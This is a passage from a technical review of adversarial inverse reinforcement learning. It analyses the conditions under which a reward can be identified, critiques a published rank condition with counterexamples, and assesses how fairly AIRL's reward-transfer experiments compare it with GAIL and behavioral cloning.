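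The sets can also overlap, so an environment can fail without strict alternation. In one of Cao and colleagues' three-state examples, state 1 leads to 2 or 3, state 2 leads to 1, and state 3 leads to 2. The agent can reach every state from every other and can complete loops of two or three steps. States 2 and 3 are linked, but state 1 can be reached directly only from state 2, which leads nowhere else. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward in state 1 and subtracting 1 in state 2 and 0.1 in state 3 leaves the expert's policy unchanged. Ergodicity alone is therefore not enough, and the self-transitions in Fu and colleagues' recipe are essential.

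Cao and colleagues use this example to show that runs with a fixed length and a known final reward give more information about the reward, because the best policy changes with the time left. They prove that seven steps are enough to determine the reward up to a constant in this environment. AIRL cannot use this information because its policy and discriminator do not take time as an input.

### Random transitions break the theorem

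Theorem 5.1 should assume deterministic dynamics but does not. A counterexample is an environment with two states and two actions, where either action leads to each state half the time. Each state can reach both, so all states are linked and the decomposability condition holds. But the actions have identical effects, so a soft-optimal expert picks each half the time under any state-only reward, and its behavior fits all such rewards.

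Suppose the ground-truth reward is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the learned reward swaps these values. The equation from the proof holds with f = 1 in the first state and f = −1 in the second, because the expected value of f at the next step is 0 for both actions. In a target environment where the agent can choose its next state, an agent maximizing the learned reward will choose the second state, where the ground-truth reward is 0.

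The proof fails at its last step. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the successors of a state must have the same f, but the equation only requires the average of f to be the same for every action. The two requirements are equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic, but with random transitions a high value at one successor can cancel a low value at another. This problem doesn't affect Theorem C.1, which assumes deterministic dynamics.

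Cao and colleagues noticed this gap. They write that Fu and colleagues did not state the role of the actions precisely and that "on some interpretations" the condition is insufficient. Their counterexample is even simpler, with only one action and every transition possible, so the agent never has a choice and an observer can learn nothing about its preferences.

### The corrected condition

Cao and colleagues give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. If some state-only reward explains the expert's policy, that policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions Φ for which

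Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)|s,a]

does not depend on the action. Kang's lecture note of June 2026 restates the condition in this form.

When the dynamics are known, the condition can be checked with linear algebra. For each action a, let T(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities, with one row per current state and one column per next state, and let a₀ be any fixed action. The condition holds if constant vectors are the only ones that all the differences T(a) − T(a₀) send to zero. In the environment where both actions have the same effect, the difference is zero, so it sends every vector to zero and the condition fails.

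For deterministic dynamics, each nonzero row of a difference matrix contains a 1 for one successor and a −1 for another. The product of such a row and Φ is zero only if Φ is equal at the two successors, so the row links those states as in Fu and colleagues' condition. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for deterministic dynamics. They prove the same for random transitions if every state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome distributions as it has possible successors. In all other cases, linking the states is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

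The example with states X and Y meets this extra requirement, even if each action has the other's effect one time in five. From X, staying leads to X and Y with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and moving leads to them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Taking 4/3 of the first pair and subtracting 1/3 of the second gives 1 and 0, the probabilities for a deterministic step to X. The expert's policy therefore contains enough information to recover the reward. AIRL still cannot recover it exactly, but only because its f cannot match the advantage when transitions are random.

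Even if the condition holds, the expert's behavior may carry very little information about the reward. Suppose that, in the environment with two equivalent actions, the first action now leads to the first state 51 percent of the time and the second action does so 49 percent of the time. Constants are again the only functions that pass. If the first state gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, the soft action values differ by 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the expert picks the first action 50.45 percent of the time. An observer would need about 49,000 recorded choices for that preference to be two standard errors from an even split. Cao and colleagues similarly note that errors in the estimated policy and transition probabilities are inevitable, so in practice the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the reward.

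Fu and colleagues' smallest experiment is probably a favorable case for transfer. They generated environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition matrices, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state and nothing elsewhere. AIRL recovered the ground truth with a state-only reward, but learned a shaped advantage with a state-action reward. Under a new transition matrix, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Comparing 4 actions in 16 states gives 48 equations for the 16 values of Φ. If the matrices come from a continuous distribution, almost certainly only a constant Φ satisfies them all.

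The same count can be used to test the assumption that the ground truth is state-only. An expert's policy in such an environment contains 48 independent numbers, three for each state, and a state-only reward has only 16, so most policies cannot be explained by a state-only reward. In the environment where both actions have the same effect, for example, no state-only reward could explain an expert that took one of them 60 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues give the exact equations a policy must satisfy to have a state-only explanation, and suggest a least-squares fit for policies that do not.

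Recovering the reward up to a constant is also necessary for transfer to arbitrary dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a broad class of problems, including those where the expert must obey safety constraints. They also show that the ambiguity in the reward can go beyond shaping terms when there are such constraints or when the expert's randomness does not come from the usual entropy bonus.

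### The rank condition of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different replacement for decomposability. A follow-up by Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls the original condition overly restrictive, unintuitive and hard to verify. Both papers start from the equation in the proof of Theorem 5.1 and average it over the actions of the optimal policy. If P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under that policy, I is the identity matrix, and b = r′ − r, the result is

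b = (γP − I)f.

Next, they consider the equation (γP − I)X = 0. If the rank of γP − I (its number of linearly independent rows) is |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, the solutions form a line. They argue that these solutions approach the constant vectors as γ approaches 1, so f and b must be constant. Their condition is therefore that P − I has rank |S| − 1, which the follow-up describes as necessary and sufficient.

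The argument has two serious problems. One is that γP − I has full rank whenever γ is below 1. If γPX = X, then at the state where X is largest in absolute value, X equals γ times an average of its entries, none of which is larger in size. This is possible only if X is zero everywhere. The rank is therefore |S| even for γ = 0.999, and it drops only when γ is exactly 1. Full rank also means that for any b, some f satisfies the averaged equation, so the equation doesn't rule out any rival reward.

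The other problem is that averaging over the policy removes the comparison between actions. In the original proof, f has to satisfy a separate equation for every action, and only that comparison limits the possible alternatives. In the environment where both actions have the same effect, every entry of P is 1/2 and P − I has rank 1, one less than the number of states. The rank condition therefore holds, yet every state-only reward fits the expert. The chessboard also satisfies the condition, although its black and white squares remain ambiguous. The rank condition only tests whether the agent's long-run movement stays within a single connected set of states.

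Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer their own counterexample to decomposability, a three-state environment with these transition probabilities under the optimal policy:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 2 can lead to all three states, so they are all linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. The paper concludes that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward here. Whether this is correct depends on what the actions do, which P does not show. Suppose there are three actions in every state, and that in state 2 each leads with certainty to a different state. An expert that uses them equally often must value the three states equally, which determines the reward up to a constant. If instead every action in state 2 leads to a uniformly random state, the expert's choices give no information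 about the reward. Both environments have the same P, but the reward is recoverable only in the first.

| Source environment | All states linked | P − I has rank one below the number of states | Policy determines the reward up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard without standing still | no | yes | no |
| Two states, both actions random | yes | yes | no |
| X and Y, actions slip one time in five | yes | yes | yes |
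| Zhang and colleagues' matrix, deterministic actions | yes | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues' matrix, actions without effect | yes | no | no |

The rank condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. Linking all the states is always necessary, and it is also sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic.

### The random-matrix argument

Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test their condition in practice, because the dynamics are unknown. They expect it to hold anyway, since real data are too noisy and complex to contain exact linear relationships. The follow-up turns this expectation into a theorem about random matrices. It treats each row of P as a draw from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes all rows of probabilities equally likely. To generate a row, one draws an independent exponential number for each state and divides each number by their sum.

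The theorem concerns the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The number of nonzero singular values equals the rank. One singular value is always zero, because each row of P sums to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the others differ from 1 by at most order |S|^(−1/4). They are therefore well above zero, and the rank is |S| − 1. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern.

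The result follows because each entry of P is 1/|S| plus a small random deviation. If every entry were exactly 1/|S|, P − I would have one singular value of 0 and the rest would equal 1. The deviations are too small to change these values much.

Real environments rarely resemble the flat distribution, under which an agent can jump from any state to any other in a single step. An agent in a maze can only reach neighboring positions, and a robot's joints cannot change their angles instantly. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with a few obstacles, which put zeros in a small number of rows of P. In a grid of 30 by 30 squares, however, each of the 900 rows has at least 896 zeros. If the agent picks one of four directions at random and stays put when it hits the edge, the second-smallest singular value of P − I is about 0.003, far below 1. In Zhang and colleagues' maze simulations,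 the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers get wider.

A similar argument applies to the correct condition. If the matrix for each action were an independent draw from the flat distribution, two actions would almost certainly be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. But the matrices would also be very similar. With 900 states, the largest singular value of their difference would be only about 0.09. The choice of action would hardly affect where the agent goes, so the expert's behavior would be only weak evidence of its preferences.

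Zhang and colleagues conclude from the rank argument that AIRL's failures to transfer come from the reinforcement learning algorithms people combine it with, rather than from its design. The argument cannot support this conclusion, because an environment can pass the rank test and still leave the reward undetermined. Their experiments provide separate evidence by comparing those algorithms directly.

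## What did the shifting-maze and disabled-ant experiments find?

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings: small random environments that a computer can solve exactly, a maze whose wall moves, and a simulated four-legged "ant" that loses the use of two legs. AIRL's state-only reward worked as well as the ground-truth reward in the random environments and almost as well in the maze. On the ant, it produced a policy that crawled forward but scored only 41 percent as much as one trained on the ground-truth reward. AIRL's state-action reward failed in all three settings.

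### How the tests worked

In each test, the researchers learned a reward in the source environment, used it to train a new policy in the target environment without demonstrations from that environment, and scored the policy with the ground-truth reward. The code repository *inverse rl*, a later adaptation of Fu's released code, has separate scripts for collecting expert data, learning the reward, and training on the disabled ant.

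Researchers usually tested a learned reward by training an agent on it in the same environment where it was learned. On the project's website, Fu, Luo and Levine compare this to "testing on your training set". They were interested in cases such as a robot that learns in a laboratory and then has to work in a home.

In the maze and ant experiments, the Berkeley group trained every policy with TRPO and averaged scores over five runs. They compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, testing each method separately with state-only and state-action rewards. They also ran GAIL's policy from the source environment in the target environment without further training. As a reference, they trained a policy in the target environment on the ground-truth reward. The difference between its score and AIRL's shows how much the agent loses by training on the learned reward instead of the true one.

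Fu and colleagues report in an appendix that AIRL's candidate reward g in the maze and ant experiments was a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of its inputs. The shaping function h and the discriminators of GAIL and GAN-GCL were small neural networks. Adversarial training tends to produce rewards that only make sense for the latest policy. By the end of training, the learner no longer makes its early mistakes, so the discriminator can stop penalizing them, but a new policy that starts from scratch will make them again. To reduce this problem, the group trained the discriminators of AIRL and GAN-GCL on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

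The group chose its settings with a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. The appendix doesn't state which measure was used to rank them. If it was the score in the target environment, the ground-truth reward indirectly helped tune a method that is supposed to work without it.

### Sixteen states and four actions

In the random environments, the agent always starts in state 1 and earns reward only by acting in state 0, so the best policy returns to state 0 as often as the dynamics allow. Because there are only 16 states, g and h can be tables, and soft value iteration can find the optimal policy for any reward. A bad result in the target environment must therefore come from the reward, not from a failure to optimize it.

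Fu and colleagues shifted the learned rewards and the ground truth to the same mean and plotted them together. The state-only reward matched the ground truth and transferred fully to a new transition matrix, while the state-action reward was a shaped advantage and was almost useless there. In a newly drawn environment, an action leads to states unrelated to those it led to before, so the expert's old preferences among actions are of little use.

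The state-only reward's success goes slightly beyond Theorem C.1, which covers only deterministic dynamics. With random transitions, g should contain some error. The comparison is a plot that gives no number for this error, so its size is unknown, but it was evidently too small to affect performance under the new transition matrix.

### The shifting maze

In the second test, the agent controls a point mass, a dot that moves around a flat floor, and has to bring it to a goal on the other side of a wall. In the source maze, the way around the wall is on the left. In the target maze the wall has moved, and the way around is on the right. (The names in later papers can be confusing here. Zhang and colleagues call the source PointMaze-Right and the target PointMaze-Left, so the names probably refer to the position of the wall.)

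An agent that repeats the expert's movements runs into the wall. A reward that is high near the goal still works, because the goal hasn't moved and the agent can learn the new route by retraining. According to Fu and colleagues, only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

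A state-only reward could fail in the same way. If training had left some of the old state values in g, positions along the left-hand route would have high rewards, and the new agent might get stuck there. The group plotted the learned reward across the maze and found little shaping of this kind.

The linear form of g may partly explain this result. If the agent observes only its position, a linear reward can only increase at a constant rate in one direction across the floor. It can't reward the agent for following a path that bends around a wall, even if that would improve the discriminator. A larger network for g would have been a harder test of whether h absorbs the shaping.

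### How the group disabled the ant

The third test changes the agent's body. The ant has a torso and four legs with two joints each, and its policy outputs one number per joint. In the source environment, it learns to run to the right. For the target environment, the group shrank and disabled the two front legs.

Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the disabled joints have a gear ratio of 1 and the others have 150. The gear ratio converts the policy's output into a turning force, so the same output produces 1/150 of the force in a disabled joint. The disabled joints remain in the simulation and the policy still outputs a number for each of them, so the researchers could apply the old reward to the new body and also run GAIL's old policy on it.

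Arnob adds that the other two legs became larger, which the AIRL paper does not mention. He suspects that these proportions made it easier for the ant to learn to move again, since other research had found that a well-chosen body can speed up learning. He did not test this with other proportions. Zhang and colleagues later added a target in which the ant's legs are twice their original length.

The healthy ant runs sideways. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the crippled ant cannot do this and has to rotate before it can make progress. Fu and colleagues report that the policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and then crawl with its two hind legs. They write in the paper that the ant turns to face the direction of travel, but on the website that it turns around and crawls backward. Either way,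 the demonstrations do not include this gait.

The ant is a harder test than the maze partly because its state includes much more information than the task requires. The expert always runs sideways, so its recordings link success with one body orientation and one pattern of leg movements. Even a state-only reward could therefore end up higher for that orientation, which would discourage the turn that the disabled ant needs to make. Theorem 5.1 rules this out only if the learned reward also fits the expert's policy in states where the ant faces another way, and the expert rarely visits those states.

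### What the ant observes and what it earns

A state-only reward can encourage running forward only if the state shows how fast the ant is moving or where it is. The AIRL paper doesn't list the ant's observations or reward terms. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), which used Fu's released code, describes the environment as a slightly modified version of Ant-v2, a standard benchmark.

According to documentation from Farama, which now maintains this family of benchmarks, the standard ant agent observes the torso's height and orientation, the joint angles, and the velocities of all these parts, including the torso's forward velocity. By default it does not observe the torso's horizontal position. If Fu's version kept these observations, g could represent the main part of the task by putting a positive weight on forward velocity.

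Including the position would have made the separation of g and h less clear. The forward reward is (x′ − x)/Δt, where x is the ant's position along the track and Δt is the length of a time step. Leaving out Δt and taking γ = 0.99, this can be written as

x′ − x = (0.99x′ − x) + 0.01x′.

The part in brackets is a shaping term with x as the potential. If the agent could observe x, the function h could absorb this part and leave g with only 0.01x′, a small reward for being further along the track. The optimal policy would be the same, but a new agent would have a much weaker signal to learn from. When the state includes the velocity but not the position, h can't depend on x, so it can't absorb this part.

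The standard ant's reward has four terms:

| Term | What it does | Can a function of the observed state represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reward | Pays for forward velocity | Yes, closely |
| Healthy reward | Pays 1 for each step on which the torso stays within a set range of heights | Yes |
| Control cost | Subtracts an amount that grows with the square of each action | No |
| Contact cost | Subtracts an amount that grows with the forces of contact | Only if the state includes those forces |

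Fu's version of the ant environment probably has no healthy reward, or a much smaller one. With the standard healthy reward, an ant that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would earn about 1,000 points. On the disabled ant, TRPO reached only 315.5 points with the ground-truth reward, and the policies that failed to move scored below zero.

The ant's ground-truth reward does seem to include the control cost. Qureshi and colleagues write that it penalizes high torques and that a state-only reward fails to recover this penalty. The ant therefore violates an assumption of all three of AIRL's theorems, that the ground-truth reward depends only on the state. Even with perfect training, a state-only g could not have recovered the ant's full reward.

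The standard ant environment also ends an episode early if the torso leaves the allowed range of heights, for example because the ant has fallen over. The AIRL paper doesn't state whether its ant environment has this rule. If it does, the undetermined constant in g could affect the result by rewarding the ant either for falling early or for staying upright without going anywhere.

### The scores

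Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs for the two target environments. Higher is better, and the ground-truth reward determines the score in every row.

| Method | Reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
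| GAIL, policy transfer | no reward transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the ground truth | ground truth | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows give the most direct evidence that the state-only restriction matters, since they differ in whether the reward can depend on the action. Removing the action from g raised the score by about 22 points in the maze and 172 on the ant. With the action included, AIRL scored about as badly in the maze as GAIL's copied policy, as one would expect if the learned reward mostly encoded the expert's old choices.

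Restricting GAN-GCL to state-only rewards made almost no difference. This is weak evidence against such rewards, because GAN-GCL had already failed to imitate the expert well on the undamaged ant. A method that doesn't learn a good reward in the source environment has no useful reward to transfer, whether or not that reward is state-only.

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward came within 0.37 points of the ground-truth reference score of −8.45. It closed 98 percent of the 21.45-point gap between GAIL's copied policy and that reference. Arnob later trained policies on the true reward with SAC, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged about −7.4 in both mazes, which suggests that the reference was close to the best possible score.

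The result for the ant is much weaker. AIRL scored 130.3 points, 41 percent of the 315.5 that TRPO earned with the ground-truth reward. Measured from GAIL's score of −58.8 instead of from zero, AIRL closed 51 percent of the gap to TRPO. Fu and colleagues write that rewards learned with their method "still produce optimal or near-optimal behavior" after a change in dynamics, which fairly describes the maze result but not the ant result. The ant experiment does show that the learned reward captured enough of the goal to teach a disabled ant a new way to move forward, while the other methods that learned from demonstrations failed to move it forward. If the score includes no bonus for staying healthy, those methods did worse than an ant standing still, which would score about zero.

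A disabled ant can also earn far more than the reference score of 315.5, which TRPO achieved with the true reward in 2017. When Arnob trained SAC on the true reward for a million steps, it averaged 1,089 points over ten runs. The 315.5 is still the right comparison for AIRL's 130.3, because both policies used TRPO.

This makes it hard to tell how good AIRL's ant reward was. The definition of a disentangled reward concerns only optimal policies, but the experiment measures the score TRPO reaches with limited training. Two rewards can share an optimal policy and still differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. A perfectly disentangled reward could therefore have scored well below 315.5, and a slightly flawed one that was easy to learn from could have come close.

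Qureshi and colleagues blame the lack of a torque penalty. In their runs, the ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. The disabled legs may make this worse. In the standard ant, the control cost depends on the command, not the resulting force, so a command to a disabled joint incurs the same penalty as an equal command to a working joint but has almost no effect. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward can learn to leave disabled joints alone, but one trained on a state-only reward has little incentive to, so its commands to them lower its ground-truth score. This explanation is plausible, but the 2017 experiments can't distinguish it from alternatives, such as a reward that still favors the old sideways posture or slow learning by TRPO. Scoring the policies on forward velocity alone would have helped, because the control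 cost would no longer directly lower their scores.

The table also gives no measure of spread across the five runs, so the 0.37-point difference in the maze could easily be noise. For the ant, the average of 130.3 could come from a reliable but mediocre method, with five similar runs in which the ant crawled slowly. It could also come from a method that often works well but sometimes fails completely, with three runs scoring about 245 and two scoring about −41.

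Each of the two larger tests also uses only one target environment. A reward that still works after one wall is moved or one pair of legs is disabled is disentangled, at best, for those changes. Only the tabular test changes the dynamics at every state, and the researchers could solve that problem exactly.

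## Is the comparison with GAIL and cloned policies a fair one?

The 2017 tests did not give GAIL and AIRL the same chance to adapt to the target environment. Fu and colleagues ran GAIL's policy there unchanged. For AIRL and GAN-GCL, they kept only the learned reward and used TRPO to train a new policy on it in the environment with the moved wall or the damaged body.

AIRL outscored GAIL by 189 points on the disabled ant and 21 in the maze. Some of that lead may come from a better reward and some from the extra training in the changed environment, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. Someone who can't train in the changed environment can still run GAIL's policy but has no use for AIRL's reward. Training there also allows options that the 2017 paper didn't try, such as training a new policy on GAIL's frozen discriminator or running GAIL again with the old demonstrations.

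### Practice alone was not enough

The other rows of the 2017 table serve as controls. Policies were also trained in the target environment on rewards from state-action AIRL and both versions of GAN-GCL, but they failed both tests, so training there does not succeed with every learned reward.

State-action AIRL is a better control than GAN-GCL, which imitated the expert poorly even before transfer. State-action AIRL scored 1,239 on the benchmark with an undamaged ant, compared with 1,089 for the state-only version, yet it transferred worse.

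State-action AIRL also gives a rough estimate of how much practice contributed. At the optimum, its reward is the expert's advantage, so a new agent trained on it learns to reproduce the old policy. The result should therefore resemble a copied policy with practice added. State-action AIRL scored only 17 points more than GAIL's copied policy on the ant, and 1 point less in the maze. By this estimate, nearly all of state-only AIRL's lead came from the form of the reward. However, the estimate treats state-action AIRL as a stand-in for GAIL's discriminator, which has a different formula and may behave differently when frozen.

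### Is GAIL's discriminator flat?

Fu and colleagues did not test the discriminator itself because they considered it unsuitable as a reward: "at optimality, it outputs 0.5 uniformly across all states and actions". GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), would then be log 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step, whatever the agent did. In episodes of fixed length, a new agent would learn nothing from it. If the agent could end the episode, it would learn to delay doing so, since every extra step would earn another 0.69. AIRL's discriminator also outputs 0.5 everywhere at the optimum, but its f still varies across states and actions.

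The argument is correct about the optimum, but real training doesn't reach it. GAIL's ant never quite matched the expert in the source environment, so a discriminator could still detect some difference. The formula for the best discriminator also determines D only where the expert or the current learner goes. A new agent starts out by stumbling and falling over, which neither of them does by the end of training. D's output for this behavior depends on what the network retained from earlier rounds, which could help or mislead the new agent.

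Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, found that GAIL's discriminator can be misleading when used as a reward. They trained GAIL on the half-cheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They also trained another policy from scratch on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, clumsy to skilled. Early discriminators could tell the clumsy data from the expert's, but the final ones could not, and they gave clumsy behavior higher rewards than skilled behavior.

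Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it trains on new data. Fu and colleagues describe mixing in samples from earlier rounds to guard against it for AIRL and GAN-GCL, but not for GAIL. This matters little if only GAIL's policy is kept, but a test of its frozen discriminator would need the same precaution.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the reward from each method and used PPO to train new policies on it, with gravity changed to between about half and almost twice Earth's. After each policy update, they checked whether the learned reward and the true reward had moved in the same direction. The table gives the share of updates where they agreed. A reward unrelated to the task should agree with the true reward about half the time.

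| Task | GAIL | GAIL with all past data | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Walker | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

GAIL's discriminator did worse than chance on the ant and better than chance on the other three tasks. State-only AIRL clearly beat it only on the ant. None of these rewards successfully trained a new policy. Training on GAIL's frozen discriminator gave worse results than running GAIL's old policy unchanged, including in the original environment. In these tasks, transferring the policy therefore treated GAIL more favorably than training on its discriminator would have.

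The only learned reward that did well came from Luo and colleagues' own method, DARL, which averages discriminators saved throughout training and limits what they can encode about the next state. Under changed gravity, it did nearly as well as the true reward. But when the researchers also changed the damping of the joints, GAIL's copied policy scored much higher on the ant than a policy trained on DARL's reward. A copied policy can be hard to beat when the old behavior still roughly works, but GAIL's policy is a much weaker baseline on the disabled ant because the old behavior no longer works there.

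### The shifting maze with every reward frozen

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) reports a more direct test, a year after AIRL. It introduces a limit on how much information about its input a discriminator can use, and adds this bottleneck to GAIL and AIRL to make VAIL and VAIRL. The researchers used Fu and colleagues' maze, called the C-maze, and a larger S-maze with two internal walls. For each maze, they learned a reward with each method, froze it, and used TRPO to train a new policy in a mirror image of the maze. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

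| Source of the frozen reward | Mirrored C-maze | Mirrored S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.14 ± 0.4 | −0.14 ± 0.3 |
| VAIL | −65.6 ± 18.9 | 20.8 ± 39.7 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | −9.18 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert's score, for comparison | −5.1 | 153.2 |

With equal practice, plain AIRL still beat GAIL in the C-maze by 9.3 points. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. Adding a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too steeply, extended AIRL's lead to 15 points and made its results much more consistent. The researchers did not try the penalty on GAIL in these mazes, so that comparison is unequal too. They tried the bottleneck on both methods, and in the C-maze it improved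 AIRL's reward but made GAIL's much worse. This suggests that smoothing alone is not enough to make GAIL's discriminator work as a reward in a changed maze.

AIRL's design seems to have a real advantage over GAIL's in the simple maze. In the harder S-maze, however, AIRL's reward without the bottleneck failed as completely as GAIL's, with or without the gradient penalty.

### Frozen rewards in Arctic shipping

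The strongest evidence that a frozen GAIL discriminator can be useful comes from a study of ship routes. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo and tanker vessels in the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. They mainly tested whether a learned reward should include a hidden description of each vessel, and found no benefit. They also tested whether each frozen reward could train a new policy.

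They divided the water into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 6.9 kilometers wide. At every step, a ship stays where it is or moves to a neighboring cell. The rewards and policies can use 20 features, including ice, wind, the ship's characteristics, and the distance and direction to the goal.

For the transfer test, the researchers froze each reward and trained a new policy on it with PPO, without demonstrations, for 200 rounds of 64 simulated voyages. They measured the share of held-out test voyages that reached the goal cell within 512 steps, averaged over the last 40 rounds. They repeated this with three random seeds.

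| Frozen reward | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| GAIL's discriminator, as −log(1 − D) | 61.7% ± 10.6% |
| Unrestricted "AIRL" reward f(s,a) | 59.1% ± 1.1% |
| The same with a hidden description of each vessel | 59.2% ± 5.2% |
| Canonical AIRL's state-only g | 80.9% ± 6.1% |
| Linear reward from maximum causal entropy IRL | 17.5% |
| No reward, random valid moves | 8.9% |

The paper reports the result for g as 0.809 ± 0.061 and most of the others as percentages. They use the same measure, since the appendix defines only one for reward transfer.

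GAIL's discriminator must have given higher rewards here to steps that led to the goal, because the new policy reached the goal seven times as often as random moves did. The reward is never negative, and reaching the goal ends the episode. If the discriminator had been flat, every step would have earned 0.69, and the policy would have earned the most by never reaching the goal.

The row for the unrestricted "AIRL" reward supports the same conclusion. In that version, the discriminator's formula leaves out the policy's action probabilities, and its log-odds are used directly as the reward. The version is closer to GAIL with a different reward formula than to the method in the 2017 paper, and its reward would also be flat at the optimum. The two scores are statistically indistinguishable.

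Training had probably stopped far from the optimum. The policy trained alongside the discriminator reached the goal 4.2 percent of the time in the version with vessel descriptions, the only version for which the study reports this rate. A new policy trained on the same frozen reward reached it 59.2 percent of the time. The first policy was still so unlike the expert that the discriminator had many differences left to detect.

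However, the dynamics did not change in this study. The test used new vessels, voyages and goals, but the map and the effect of every action stayed the same. A reward that encodes the expert's preferences among actions can still work under these conditions, even if it would fail after a wall moved. The results therefore show that a frozen GAIL discriminator can be useful, but not that it would still work after a change like the one in the ant experiment.

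AIRL's state-only g did best, 19 points ahead of GAIL's discriminator. With three seeds, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors. The dynamics didn't change, so better handling of new dynamics can't explain it. The linear reward's success rate peaked at 38.5 percent, then fell to 17.5 percent with more training, because PPO learned that staying in high-reward cells earned more reward than finishing the voyage.

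### Cloned policies and recycled demonstrations

Comparisons with behavioral cloning have been unequal in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cloned the expert in the source environment and ran the cloned policy unchanged in the target, but they used AIRL's rewards to train new policies in the target. They tested five pairs of environments, whose targets were two mazes, the disabled ant, and the ant with lengthened legs. Their best combination of AIRL and a reinforcement learning algorithm beat the cloned policy in all five pairs. They did not test a frozen GAIL discriminator.

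Equal practice would do little for a cloned policy, because cloning produces no reward to practice on. If the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities were used as a reward, a soft-optimal agent would only relearn the cloned policy. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues left cloned policies out of their transfer test because they provide no reward to freeze. The comparison with cloning is unequal, but only because of a real limitation of cloning. GAIL does produce something to practice on, so this justification doesn't apply to it.

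Researchers can also reuse the demonstrations directly in the target environment. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) compares two ways of using demonstrations from a healthy ant. In "reward transfer", the researchers learned a reward on the healthy ant and used it to train a new policy for the disabled ant. In "data transfer", they ran the whole IRL method on the disabled ant, with the healthy ant's demonstrations as the target.

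| Method | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| ML-IRL, the paper's own method | 187.69 | 221.51 |

For f-IRL and ML-IRL, reusing the demonstrations worked better than reusing the reward, so for these methods, at least, the benefit of learning the reward on a healthy body is unclear if the demonstrations are still available. AIRL scored higher with the reused reward (130.3) than with the reused demonstrations (−5.39), but the two scores may not be comparable. The 130.3 is identical to the 2017 figure, which suggests that the researchers copied it, while the −5.39 must come from a newer experiment. They also report that AIRL performed poorly in their ordinary imitation tests despite considerable tuning. They did not run GAIL in either setting.

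Ni and colleagues included GAIL in their disabled-ant comparison, again as a policy run unchanged. They give its score as −29.9, but that is the 2017 score for the maze, and the 2017 score for the ant was −58.8. Their AIRL and ground-truth scores also match those from 2017, so the GAIL figure is probably a copying error and adds no independent evidence.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would freeze the reward from every method, including GAIL's discriminator, and train a new policy on each with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience in the target environment. Every method would need the same protection against forgetting and the same options for smoothing. The dynamics would have to change, as they did in the mirrored mazes but not in the Arctic study. The test would also include the copied policy without further training, and GAIL trained from scratch in the target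 environment on the old demonstrations, to show whether transferring a reward is worthwhile at all.

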